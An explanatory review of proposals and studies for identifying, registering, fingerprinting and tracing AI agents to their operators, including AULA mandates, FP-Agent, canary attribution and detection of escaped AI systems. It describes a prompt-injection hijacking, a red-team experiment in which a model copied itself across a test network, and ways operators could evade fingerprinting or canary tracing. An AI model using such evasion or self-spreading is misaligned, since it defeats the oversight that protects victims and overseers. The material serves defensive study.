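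3. The agent carries a signed credential based on the mandate. If it creates another agent, the new one gets its own entry and a credential that cannot grant more authority than its creator has.
4. Before each significant action, a software checkpoint, the "legal interlock", compares the action with the mandate. It can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to the responsible person. The other party's checkpoint verifies the agent's credential.

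In the Porto example, the checkpoint should have blocked the second reservation if the mandate had allowed only one in total, but all 40 might have gone through if it had allowed any room under €150 a night. Blycha and colleagues accept that the checkpoint cannot enforce a limit that nobody wrote down, and that a badly drafted mandate can do more harm than good.

The public register would show an agent's status but not its owner's name. A separate service, the control plane, would keep a fuller record of the agent's actions and share it only with the parties concerned.

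The responsible party could revoke an agent's authority through the control plane, which would also cancel the credentials of any agents below it. Others might still accept the agent until their checkpoints received notice of the revocation or the agent's credential expired. Even after revocation, the program could keep running wherever its operator had put it.

#### Credentials in hardware

A thief who copies a credential could use it to pose as the registered agent. For robots, drones and other physical machines, AULA would keep the credential in a dedicated chip, so that someone who took over the machine's software could not extract it and use it elsewhere. The chip would also enforce some of the mandate's rules, and could stop the machine when its owner revoked its authority.

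Even then, an intruder could use the machine's processor to run an AI model. The chip would also do little about agents that visit websites, because an operator can move these programs from one computer to another. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that such agents have "no equivalent binding".

#### Refusing unregistered agents

AULA relies on banks, shops and other participants to turn away unregistered agents. An organisation could adopt this rule without waiting for a law. Some banks have gone further and begun blocking outside agents from customer accounts, because they have no agreed way to verify what the customer authorised.

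Blycha and colleagues also see the rule as a defence against agents that copy themselves. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team made each computer on a test network trivially easy to break into. An openly available model then spread to all eight computers in four of five trials. Under AULA, an unregistered copy could not buy computing power from a cloud company that followed the rule, but it could still use the computers it had broken into.

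As with Chan's proposal to require IDs, a service first has to recognise that its visitor is an agent. Blycha and colleagues suggest separate entrances for agents and "liveness" checks, which test whether a real person is present. They claim these measures, together with registration, would prevent agents from passing as people at an organisation's own boundary. That seems too optimistic, because an agent in an ordinary browser can use the entrance for people, and a liveness check strict enough to stop it would also burden every human customer.

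### The effect of wider registration

Blycha and colleagues claim that the reduction in harm rises with the share of participants that register. An example shows when this would be true. Suppose criminals run 100 of 10,000 agents. If 95% of all agents register but none of the criminals' agents do, the 500 unregistered agents are the 100 criminal ones and 400 harmless ones.

Each agent then tries once to enter a service:

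| Agents registered | What services do | Criminal agents admitted | Harmless agents refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Admit everyone | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | Refuse unregistered agents and recognise all of them | 0 | 400 |
| 95% | Refuse unregistered agents but recognise only half | 50 | 200 |
| 99% | Admit everyone | 100 | 0 |
| 99% | Refuse unregistered agents but recognise only half | 50 | 0 |

If services admit everyone, the register keeps out no criminal agents, and raising registration from 95% to 99% doesn't change that. If services refuse unregistered agents, the number of criminal agents they stop depends on how many agents they can recognise. Raising registration to 99% doesn't stop any more criminal agents, but it lets in the 200 harmless agents that services would otherwise refuse.

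That could help indirectly. A shop that would lose few honest customers by refusing unregistered agents has less reason to admit them, so more shops might adopt the rule. Until most shops do, criminals can go to the ones that have not. Even the figure of 50 makes the register look more effective than it is, because a refused agent can change its browser or network address and try again.

The claim is more convincing for honest agents that go wrong. If prompt injections hijacked 1% of the 9,900 honest agents, 99 would be affected. At 95% registration, about 95 of them would have a mandate and a checkpoint to limit the damage. At 99%, all of them would. Wider registration would help here even if no service refused anyone, as long as the mandates were sensible and the checkpoints worked.

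Nobody has yet published a test of the claim. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare AULA with existing controls, and they plan to measure how the results change with the share of agents that are registered.

### Costs and objections

Compulsory registration would be hardest on people who build agents for themselves or give the software away. Someone whose home-made agent renews library books might have to register it, write a mandate and run a checkpoint. AULA ties each entry to a particular state of the software, so they might also have to update the entry whenever they changed the agent. The requirement covers only "consequential activity", which could exempt the library agent, but an open-source developer cannot know whether strangers will use a program for something consequential.

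Blycha and colleagues expect mandates to create a new market for lawyers, whose fees a bank can afford more easily than a volunteer can. They also describe Kevin Werbach's tiered alternative, in which basic registration gives an agent only an identifier and full registration adds a financial bond. Such a scheme could place much lighter requirements on hobbyists.

The records would also be a tempting target for surveillance. Although the public register would leave out owners' names, the control planes would record agents' significant actions and could link them to people's national digital identities. By default these records would omit the content of each exchange, but a list of the clinics, lawyers and campaign groups that someone's agent had contacted would still reveal a lot about that person. Mandates could also require registered agents to report any unregistered ones they encountered.

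Large firms might also gain control of the system, as critics fear with Web Bot Auth. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI companies should not own the infrastructure that governs them, and want an independent registrar with duties to a court or regulator. This safeguard is sensible, but the registrar would still depend on Nooriam, the company that develops AULA's protocols, for specifications, testing and certification. Blycha and colleagues suggest an independent standards body could take over these tasks later.

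Agents also work across borders. Each country would have its own register under AULA, and a common format would let a hotel in Porto check an agent registered in Singapore. This works only if the foreign register is trustworthy. If one country accepted false owners for a fee, criminals could register their agents there, just as shipowners can register ships in countries with lax rules. A hotel could refuse agents from countries with poor registers or none, but it would lose honest guests who use those agents.

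Finally, many agents exist only briefly. A travel assistant might create ten helpers to compare hotels and discard them a few minutes later. AULA would register each helper when it was created and keep the record afterwards. This would preserve evidence, but revoking a helper after it had finished its work would not protect anyone. Registering helpers also requires cooperation from the software that creates them, and Blycha and colleagues say the connections to the major systems still need to be built. They have not yet reported how much delay the checks would add. The register could instead keep a lasting entry for the operator, who would record each helper's instance identifier in its own logs. This would probably cost less and still give a victim someone to contact.

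### Laws and government plans

None of the laws that Blycha and colleagues discuss as precedents requires AI agents in general to register. The closest is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market or into service. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, but does not control what the system does. Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside this requirement.

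Blycha and colleagues propose that governments extend their digital identity laws to cover agents, and report that no national identity framework yet verifies an agent. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents. Singapore is exploring whether it could adapt the domain name system to track agents and whether it needs a national registry, according to a Straits Times report of 4 November that Blycha and colleagues cite. On the same day, the minister Jasmin Lau told Singapore's parliament that the government was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

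## Telling agents apart by their behaviour

Registers, signatures and mandates only help with agents that take part. In 2026, two groups of university researchers tested whether browsing agents can be identified by the technical details of their browsers or by the way they type, scroll and click. On their own test sites, the researchers could identify the agents almost perfectly from their behaviour, but picking out the rogue ones is a different and much harder task.

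### Browser and behavioural fingerprints

A browser fingerprint combines details that a website can read from a visitor's browser, such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Millions of people may share any one of these details, but far fewer share the whole set. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern of typing, scrolling, clicking or timing.

Wang and colleagues collected both browser and behavioural data for FP-Agent, the classifier they published in May 2026. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, adding three cheap keyboards to a shopping cart, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary. Seven agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) each did 1,000 trials, divided among the tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions. Every visitor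 had a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each record. They reduced each record to 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones.

The browser features mostly reflected the computer the agent ran on. On a Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all had the same fingerprint. Other agents had unusual fingerprints. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, whether it claimed to be on Linux or on a Mac. Skyvern reported New York time from a computer set to Los Angeles time.

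Behaviour differed much more, especially typing:

| Visitor | How it enters text | Average gap between keys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Type | 120 milliseconds |
| Skyvern | Types the last 20 characters and inserts any earlier ones at once | 9.5 milliseconds |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the whole field at once, but types if told to | 0.6 milliseconds |
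| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Paste | None |

The students' timing was also far less regular. The standard deviation of their gaps was 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. ChatGPT Agent also pasted with Ctrl+V even when it claimed to be on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, whereas a person's pointer travels across the page in a curve. Scrolling varied by agent. Skyvern and Manus often jumped directly to the part of the page they needed, probably because they located it by reading the page's code. Others, including Atlas and Comet, scrolled down in short bursts, as an agent would if it needed a new screenshot after each step.

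### What FP-Agent scored

Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. For each session, it had to choose among eight labels, one for each agent and one for humans. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of sessions given a label that really belong under it. Recall is the share of sessions belonging under a label that receive it. The formula is:

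F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier labels 100 sessions as Manus, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30 Manus sessions. Its precision is 90/100, or 0.90, and its recall is 90/120, or 0.75, which gives an F1 of about 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.

FP-Agent's average score across the eight labels was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behavioural features alone and 1.0000 with both. The combined score took about a minute of activity to level off and the behavioural score about three, and a program testing stolen passwords could finish in that time.

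The researchers also switched on the controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan and sent the same seven agents to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots and so probably identified itself. It stopped some requests from the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which they had trained on these seven agents on the same site. Cloudflare's free controls are meant mainly for crawlers and assistants that identify themselves, and the study did not cover its paid products. Still, a small website cannot count on the free plan to stop an undeclared agent.

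### Adding network traces

A site can learn something about a visitor even before the visitor types or clicks. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, June 2026) added three kinds of evidence from network traffic: the timing of requests, the headers that accompany each request, and the TLS handshake. The handshake sets up an encrypted connection, and during it a browser lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference.

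In one experiment, six agents each ran 30 times on a test site with seven pages of small puzzles. The agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers visited the site 30 times each. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Another page had a quiz whose answers were misleadingly labelled in the page's code, to show whether an agent was reading the code or the screen.

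Some agents had obvious faults in their headers. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, two headers identified different browsers. The headers of the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost identical, so the classifier could not separate them without data on their behaviour.

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
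| Timing of requests | 0.852 |
| TLS handshake | 0.744 |
| Request headers | 0.790 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.000 |
| Everything combined | 1.000 |

The last two scores leave out the crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour. They are also based on complete visits, and after only three requests the combined classifier scored just over 0.6.

AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern behaved differently in this study even though all three ran on the same OpenAI model. Their fingerprints therefore seem to come largely from the software around the model, which an operator can change.

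### Why the scores may not last

FP-Agent's test set included 109 of the students' sessions, about a fifth of them, and the combined classifier got all 109 right. Its false positive rate could still be about 2.7%. At that rate, it would have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors in 109 human sessions, and on a site with a million human visits a day it would mistake 27,000 of them for agents. The 109 sessions also came from at most 56 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions from 109 different people. By the same calculation, the 30 human sessions in Kang's study cannot rule out a rate of about 9.5%.

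Undergraduates at one university are not typical of people online either. The most important feature in FP-Agent's combined classifier was whether the visitor had pasted anything. Someone who pastes an address, dictates a message or lets a password manager fill in a form produces few keystrokes. Someone using a phone has no mouse pointer, and some disabled people navigate entirely by keyboard. A site that applied these rules without testing them on such visitors could block many of these people.

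Earlier research on Twitter shows that a bot detector's nearly perfect score can be misleading. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined the collections of accounts used to train and test bot detectors. On one popular collection, a complex neural network was essentially perfect, but a rule based on a single yes/no question was 98% accurate. One such rule worked only because the human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". Detectors trained on some collections did poorly on others because they had learned how researchers gathered the accounts and little about bots in general.

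Classifiers in both 2026 studies could have relied on similar shortcuts. Kang's 30 participants all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so a classifier could have recognised the laptop instead of a human visitor. Kang and colleagues checked for this by removing features that might reveal where the traffic came from. The F1 for humans fell from 0.966 to 0.836 on the TLS handshake, while the combined score stayed at 1.000. However, four of the six agents skipped the last puzzle in every run, and the behavioural features included which pages a visitor opened. This difference could have helped the classifier on this site but would be useless on another.

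Wang and colleagues examined the problem more directly by training FP-Agent on two tasks and testing it on the third. With behaviour alone, its F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the same few computers supplied those features for both training and testing, so they probably helped more than they would on a public website.

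Fingerprints also change as developers update their products. Wang's group recorded Skyvern typing up to 20 characters in each field, while Kang's group recorded almost no keystrokes from it. The two groups may have used different versions. Neither study tested its classifier on later releases. FP-Agent can only give a visitor one of its eight labels, so it cannot report that a visitor is an agent it wasn't trained on.

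The agents in these studies were not trying to hide, but a criminal's agent might. Browser Use's code sets a pause of 18 milliseconds between keys, although the browser handles the keystrokes in bursts, so the website measures a shorter gap. The code is public, so anyone could replace that number with irregular delays copied from a real typist. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person in every respect at once, from the TLS handshake to mouse movements, would be expensive, but they have not yet tested their classifier against anyone who tried.

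### Recognising products

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the agent product. Browser Use types with the same short gaps whether it is renewing someone's library books or testing stolen passwords for a thief. In the Porto example, the hijacked travel assistant would have scrolled and clicked like every other copy while it booked 40 rooms. Wang and colleagues say they set out to detect agents "regardless of intent". Neither study included a rogue agent, so neither score measures how well behaviour separates rogue agents from legitimate ones.

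Recognising the product could still help a service notice undeclared agents, which the proposals for compulsory identifiers and registration depend on. It could also expose some impostors, such as a visitor that claims to be ChatGPT Agent but types like Skyvern. A shop could use it to offer likely agents a simpler page, and sometimes mistaking a person for an agent would do little harm there.

To find rogue agents, a platform has to look at what agents do with their access, such as how many rooms they book, how many passwords they try or which files they open. Honest agents sometimes do unusual things too, and they probably far outnumber rogue ones.

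### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 agents, of which 100 are rogue. It uses a detector that catches 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The detector will flag 99 rogue agents and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the agents it flags are rogue.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about systems that watch for break-ins to computers. He argued that the false alarm rate is what limits them. The table shows why, using the same million agents:

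| Rogue agents caught | Honest agents wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | About 10,100 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | About 1,100 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | About 1,100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | About 200 | 50% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises the share of alarms that are right from 9% to 50%, while catching the last rogue agent barely changes it. The base rate matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million agents were rogue, about 91% of the original detector's alarms would be right. Nobody has published the share of agents that are rogue, so a platform cannot calculate in advance what share of its alarms will be right and has to investigate a sample of them.

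The example also assumes that the detector judges each agent only once. If it judged every visit and its mistakes were independent, an honest agent that made 100 visits would have nearly a 10% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

### Measured mistakes on Twitter

Researchers have measured false positive rates among Twitter accounts, often finding them much higher than 0.1%. Most of the evidence concerns Botometer, a tool that scored each account on how much it resembled a bot. Many published studies counted every account above a chosen score as a bot.

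Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran Botometer on accounts that undoubtedly belonged to people. In April 2018, at the usual threshold, it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's developers had added those accounts to its training data. That month it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 17.7% of Reuters journalists. It also missed many real bots, including 60.7% of those in Botwiki, a public collection.

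Gallwitz and Kreil then examined by hand 109 followers of German political parties that the tool had scored as bots, and found that none was a bot. Of 121 accounts that another study had counted as bots in discussions of vaccines, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting job offers. New accounts with a single tweet got very high bot scores, and accounts that had been quiet for months often got high scores too. Gallwitz and Kreil checked only flagged accounts, so they could not measure how many malicious bots the tool missed.

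Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, calculated how such errors affect the results when bots are a minority. They assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and used a stricter threshold from an earlier study. Of the accounts above that threshold, 41% were human, and the tool still missed about 80% of the bots. This means the tool flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, a rate that FP-Agent's 109 test sessions are too few to rule out. At the same error rates, if bots had made up 1% of accounts, more than 90% of the flagged accounts would have been human.

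The tool also did worse on people unlike those its developers had in mind. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Scores also changed over time. During three months of daily checks, 27.2% of one group of known bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A website using a behavioural detector would need to retest it in each country and language the site served, and after each major update to the agents or the detector.

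### Comparing an agent with its own past

A platform that can identify an agent can compare the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Unusual activity then stands out even if the agent types and scrolls like every other copy of the same model. For example, an agent that has checked expense claims every weekday for a year and suddenly opens the payroll files deserves a closer look, even if another agent opens those files every day.

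Microsoft offers this kind of anomaly detection for agents registered in Entra. The system learns each agent's normal activity, then flags the agent if it signs in unusually often or opens resources it does not usually use. It also flags failed attempts to open resources the agent has no permission to use, and sign-ins on behalf of a user whose own account looks compromised. An administrator can mark the alarm as correct or a false positive, dismiss it, or disable the agent. A company can also set a rule that blocks high-risk agents automatically.

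This comes closer than fingerprinting to checking whether an agent is staying within its authority. It could catch an agent hijacked through prompt injection, or a thief using an agent's stolen credentials. However, all the detections for agents run after the agent has acted, so the payroll files may be gone before the alarm appears. Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for agents. For ordinary user accounts, Microsoft warns that its detection of abnormal login tokens has a "higher than normal chance" of false positives, because the company set it to catch more stolen tokens.

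An agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to its legitimacy in several common situations. A new agent has no history, and a short-lived helper agent may finish its work before it builds one up. Comparing an agent with its own past also makes an honest agent look abnormal when its user gives it a new job, and misses an agent that has served a criminal from the start and keeps doing the same thing. A hotel site that a stranger's agent visits once a year has almost no history to compare, unless the agent carries a lasting identifier.

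Social networks can partly make up for this by looking at how accounts are connected. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Facebook used to find abusive accounts, based on the links between accounts as well as what each one does. A criminal with a thousand agents could keep each one's activity modest, but the agents might all contact the same people or send money to the same place.

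### What to do with an alarm

If the platform in the example banned every agent its detector flagged, it would cut off about 1,000 honest agents to stop 99 rogue ones. Facebook faced the same problem with fake accounts. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) estimates that on a platform with billions of users, a detector that was right 99% of the time would still wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people every day. Facebook therefore sent suspected fake accounts through checks such as confirming a phone number, which let real users regain access. It could make the checks harder when the detector's confidence was higher.

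A platform could treat its 1,100 suspicious agents similarly. It could start by slowing them down, for instance by limiting each to one booking an hour. This would barely affect most honest users, but it would have interrupted the 40 bookings in Porto after the first.

It could then send a message to the user's phone asking them to confirm what the agent was doing. The woman who wanted one room would say no to a second, which would reveal the hijacking. A criminal would approve whatever their own agent was doing, so confirmation protects honest users better than it exposes malicious operators.

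A person needs to review the remaining suspicious cases. At ten minutes each, 1,100 alarms would take one reviewer more than four working weeks. A second automatic check could shorten the list. If it recognised 90% of the rogue agents and wrongly kept only 5% of the honest ones, about 89 rogue and 50 honest agents would remain, so almost two-thirds of the alarms would be right. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that both react to fast typing, for example, would flag many of the same honest agents.

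A ban is easier to justify once a reviewer has found evidence of harm and the operator has had a chance to respond. Kozlov and colleagues accept that a platform may disable accounts directly where it can estimate the monetary cost of both kinds of error, but say it can usually do so only in narrow cases such as online purchases. Even then, a shop can often refuse a suspicious order without closing the customer's account.

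Attackers learn to pass these checks, so the platform has to keep measuring how well the checks work. After changing a check, Facebook kept a small share of accounts on the old version and compared them with the rest over time. The comparison revealed three cases in which attackers had adapted to a change.

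## Tracing an unidentified agent to its operator

A site can spot a rogue agent without learning who is running it. Suppose the travel assistant that reserved 40 rooms in Porto had carried no signature or identifier. The booking site would have a record of the visit, and the model provider would have the session log and the account behind it. But the provider would have no reason to connect that session with a hotel's complaint, and the site would not know which provider to contact or which session to ask about.

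*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls tracing an agent to its operator "agent attribution". Investigators can already do this case by case, by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. OpenAI and Hugging Face did so in July by comparing evidence. The paper argues that this approach will not keep up if agents cause incidents faster than people can investigate them, and it proposes a shortcut.

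### Planting a canary

The shortcut relies on planting canaries for the agent to read:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. The investigator places a canary where the agent will read it, and notes the time when it does.
3. The investigator sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating model provider.
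4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks any matches. It can then warn, slow down or suspend the account behind a match, or pass the details on through a legal process.

The canary could be a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to the agent. In the Porto example, the site might not need to plant one, because booking sites already give every reservation its own confirmation number, and Chocron and colleagues accept any string that is long enough and unique within the window. The site could hand over those numbers days later, as long as the provider still had its logs.

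Placing a canary is easiest when the agent is already in a conversation. The target of a romance scam, for example, can put one in the next reply. An agent that chooses its own destinations is harder to reach, because the investigator has to predict where it will go next. If it is working through a company's staff list, for example, the investigator may be able to leave canaries at the next destinations, with an alarm that records when something reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the investigator learns nothing, but nobody is falsely accused. A single canary on a public page would match every agent that read the page, so it is better for the site to show each visitor a different one.

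### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text canary is easy to search for and very unlikely to match by accident. In tests where the operator did not filter what the agent read, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into conversations and every random identifier they had put into a server's responses.

Ordinary processing can destroy exact text. A phone agent's speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. In the published results, each of the eight kinds of visible code survived more than 60% of the time when a language model condensed the web pages first. An operator who wants to avoid being traced can also remove or reword such codes.

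Chocron and colleagues therefore add canaries carried by meaning, style or structure. Someone replying to a scam agent might give unusually exact figures, mention particular streets, or raise an objection and dismiss it before making a point. Rewording the message often leaves these features in place. The provider uses a trained classifier to look for them in its logs.

Plenty of honest people are precise about numbers, so one such property identifies nobody. The investigator instead draws a secret set of *k* properties from a longer list, and the provider reports sessions that contain at least *m* of them. Suppose *k* is five, and each property occurs in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary session contains four or more is:

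5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

That is 0.046%, or about 46 of every 100,000 sessions. Requiring all five properties to match would cut this to about one, but the search would miss the agent if its software lost a single property. Requiring three would tolerate two losses but produce about 856 false matches.

### Tests on three kinds of agent

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. A language model wrote 200,000 twelve-turn conversations, of which about 180,000 were left unmarked for comparison. The team also planted canaries in 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. In the hacking test, an agent built on a small open-weight model attempted 15 exercises in breaking into websites, and the team used 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches. The list had 30 properties for conversations and 28 for the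 other two tests.

The last column below applies each measured error rate to a window with 100,000 active sessions.

| Test | Properties that must match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched | False matches in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Conversation | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
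| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Cyber | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

The web test's false match rate for four of five properties is more than 200 times the 0.046% in the worked example, partly because the real properties are common. In the cyber test, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session, so a typical property appeared in more than a fifth of those sessions. If the properties had appeared independently at that rate, about 1% of unmarked sessions would have matched four of five. The measured rate was 3.6%, which suggests that some properties tend to occur together.

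These rates are good enough to narrow a search but not to accuse anyone. Only one of the 100,000 sessions belongs to the agent in question, so even the strictest conversation rule would return about 200 unrelated sessions and would miss the right one a fifth of the time. Behavioural detectors have the same base-rate problem. The ranking should help, since a session with all nine properties comes before one with six.

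An investigator who can reach the agent again could plant a second set of properties and keep only the accounts that match both times. If each account had one session and the errors were independent, the 1,500 false matches in the first row would fall to about 22. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because an account that handles similar material all day would tend to match again.

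The tests probably make the method look better than it is. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare samples of equal length. Each case in the web test was a single page, but a real session may cover dozens, giving the properties many more chances to appear by accident. No model provider has reported trying the method on its live logs.

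### What an evading operator gives up

An operator who expects canaries can use software to alter or discard incoming material before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues argue that this also harms the agent, because the canaries are part of the information it needs for its task.

They first tested general rewording on the five-property rules, which had the higher detection rates. Detection barely changed for web pages, at 96.2%, but fell to 92.9% for cyber sessions and 83.1% for conversations. They then gave the operator the full list of possible properties, but not the investigator's secret choice. Detection remained at 93.9% for web pages, which tend to repeat their subject in many places, but fell to 71.4% for cyber sessions and 19.2% for conversations.

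It is less clear how much evasion hurts the operator. In a separate conversation test with nine properties, the targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that loses its victim's name and the sum they discussed will probably earn less. But Chocron and colleagues did not measure this damage in the five-property test, where evasion worked best. In the cyber test with five properties, the agent solved 25.0% of its exercises with targeted rewriting and 21.4% without it. The rewriting did not lower the agent's score there, but 28 sessions are too few to rule out some harm.

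An operator could also discard anything that might contain enough canaries, but without knowing the secret set, the operator would have to throw away 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages or 42.7% of unmarked cyber sessions. Ignoring more than four in five potential victims would ruin most scams, but someone copying websites for resale might accept skipping almost half the pages.

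### Marking the agent's output instead

A provider could instead put a hidden mark, or watermark, in the text its models write. A watermark can sometimes identify the account that requested a text, so Chocron and colleagues go too far when they dismiss the method as proving, at best, which model wrote it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a watermark that varies by user. On unaltered text, it picked the right user out of 100,000 half the time, with a false positive rate of one in a million. *SAEMark* (2025) describes embedding a user identifier by having the model write several versions of each sentence and keeping those that fit a secret key.

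A watermark would let a victim submit an old message without having to reach the agent again. But the provider would have to mark every customer's text in advance, and rewording can remove the mark. An agent that books rooms by clicking buttons and entering dates also leaves little text to examine.

### Logs, providers and investigators

Canary tracing depends on providers keeping logs that link each session to an account. If an operator used a no-logging service, which some cloud companies offer, the provider would have no record of the canary. Requiring all providers to keep logs for a few days would close this gap but would also create a large store of private conversations.

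The security company Dragos showed how exposed such data can be by planting canaries in prompts to AI services. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts containing unique fake secrets and watched for anyone who used them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers were stealing prompts at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to prevent storage. Dragos also found an AI lab that had kept at least one full prompt for weeks.

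Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, that nobody has broken into it, and that its records lead to the operator's account. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model, and several hundred passed through a system it could not identify. If an operator buys access through a reseller, the company running the model may have only the reseller's name, and the investigator would then need the reseller's records too.

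Providers also have to cooperate. The investigator usually doesn't know which model an agent uses, so a single provider that refuses to search can leave the case unsolved. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One specialist interviewed for the paper thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share AI safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic solution.

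Investigators' powers also need limits. A government could plant a canary on an opposition party's website and ask providers which users' assistants had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, limit how many requests each body can make, and record the requests for later audit. These safeguards are necessary, but they offer little protection in a country where the government decides what counts as a legitimate reason.

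The provider runs the search, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated conversations. But searching by meaning rather than exact wording requires the provider to run a classifier over every session in the time window, and each false match could lead an employee to read an innocent customer's session. A provider could reasonably review a session based on a weak match, but it should require much stronger evidence before suspending an account or giving a customer's name to the police.

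Even a correct match identifies only an account, but a thief or a hidden instruction may have been directing the agent. The next step is to find which earlier input led to the harmful action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a method, tested on simulated interactions, for finding that input in an agent's history, and warns that its results do not "assign responsibility to individuals".

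### Agents on their operators' own machines

This kind of tracing doesn't work if the operator runs the model privately, because no outside provider has logs to search. Chocron and colleagues do not cover such agents. They argue that even criminals often prefer hosted models, which are easier to use and more capable, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. But reliable tracing would give criminals a new reason to switch to privately run models.

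Bollinger and colleagues looked for other traces. Their study, published in June 2026, draws on existing research and 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and public-source investigation. It covers AI systems that act outside human direction and excludes criminals who use AI as a tool, although some of the traces would be similar. What an outsider can see depends on where the agent runs:

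| How the agent runs | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| In a company's cloud account | Accidental leaks, such as exposed log files |
| Inside a software supplier's product | The supplier's general security and any published list of components |
| On a local computer, with a hosted model | Connections to the model provider |
| Entirely on the operator's computer | Almost nothing, apart from occasional leaks or faults in public code |

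One interviewee described watching for connections to model providers as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". However, this requires access to network records, many ordinary programs make the same connections, and an agent that runs its own model doesn't make them.

Spending is not much more revealing. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent using a hosted model might produce five million tokens (pieces of words) a day, at a cost of about $75. Few companies would notice that on a bill. A private model doesn't generate that bill, but a very capable one needs a lot of hardware: at least eight to 16 specialised processors, according to one interviewee, which the operator would have to buy, rent or steal. Bollinger and colleagues say research on agents' financial traces is still limited and call for more.

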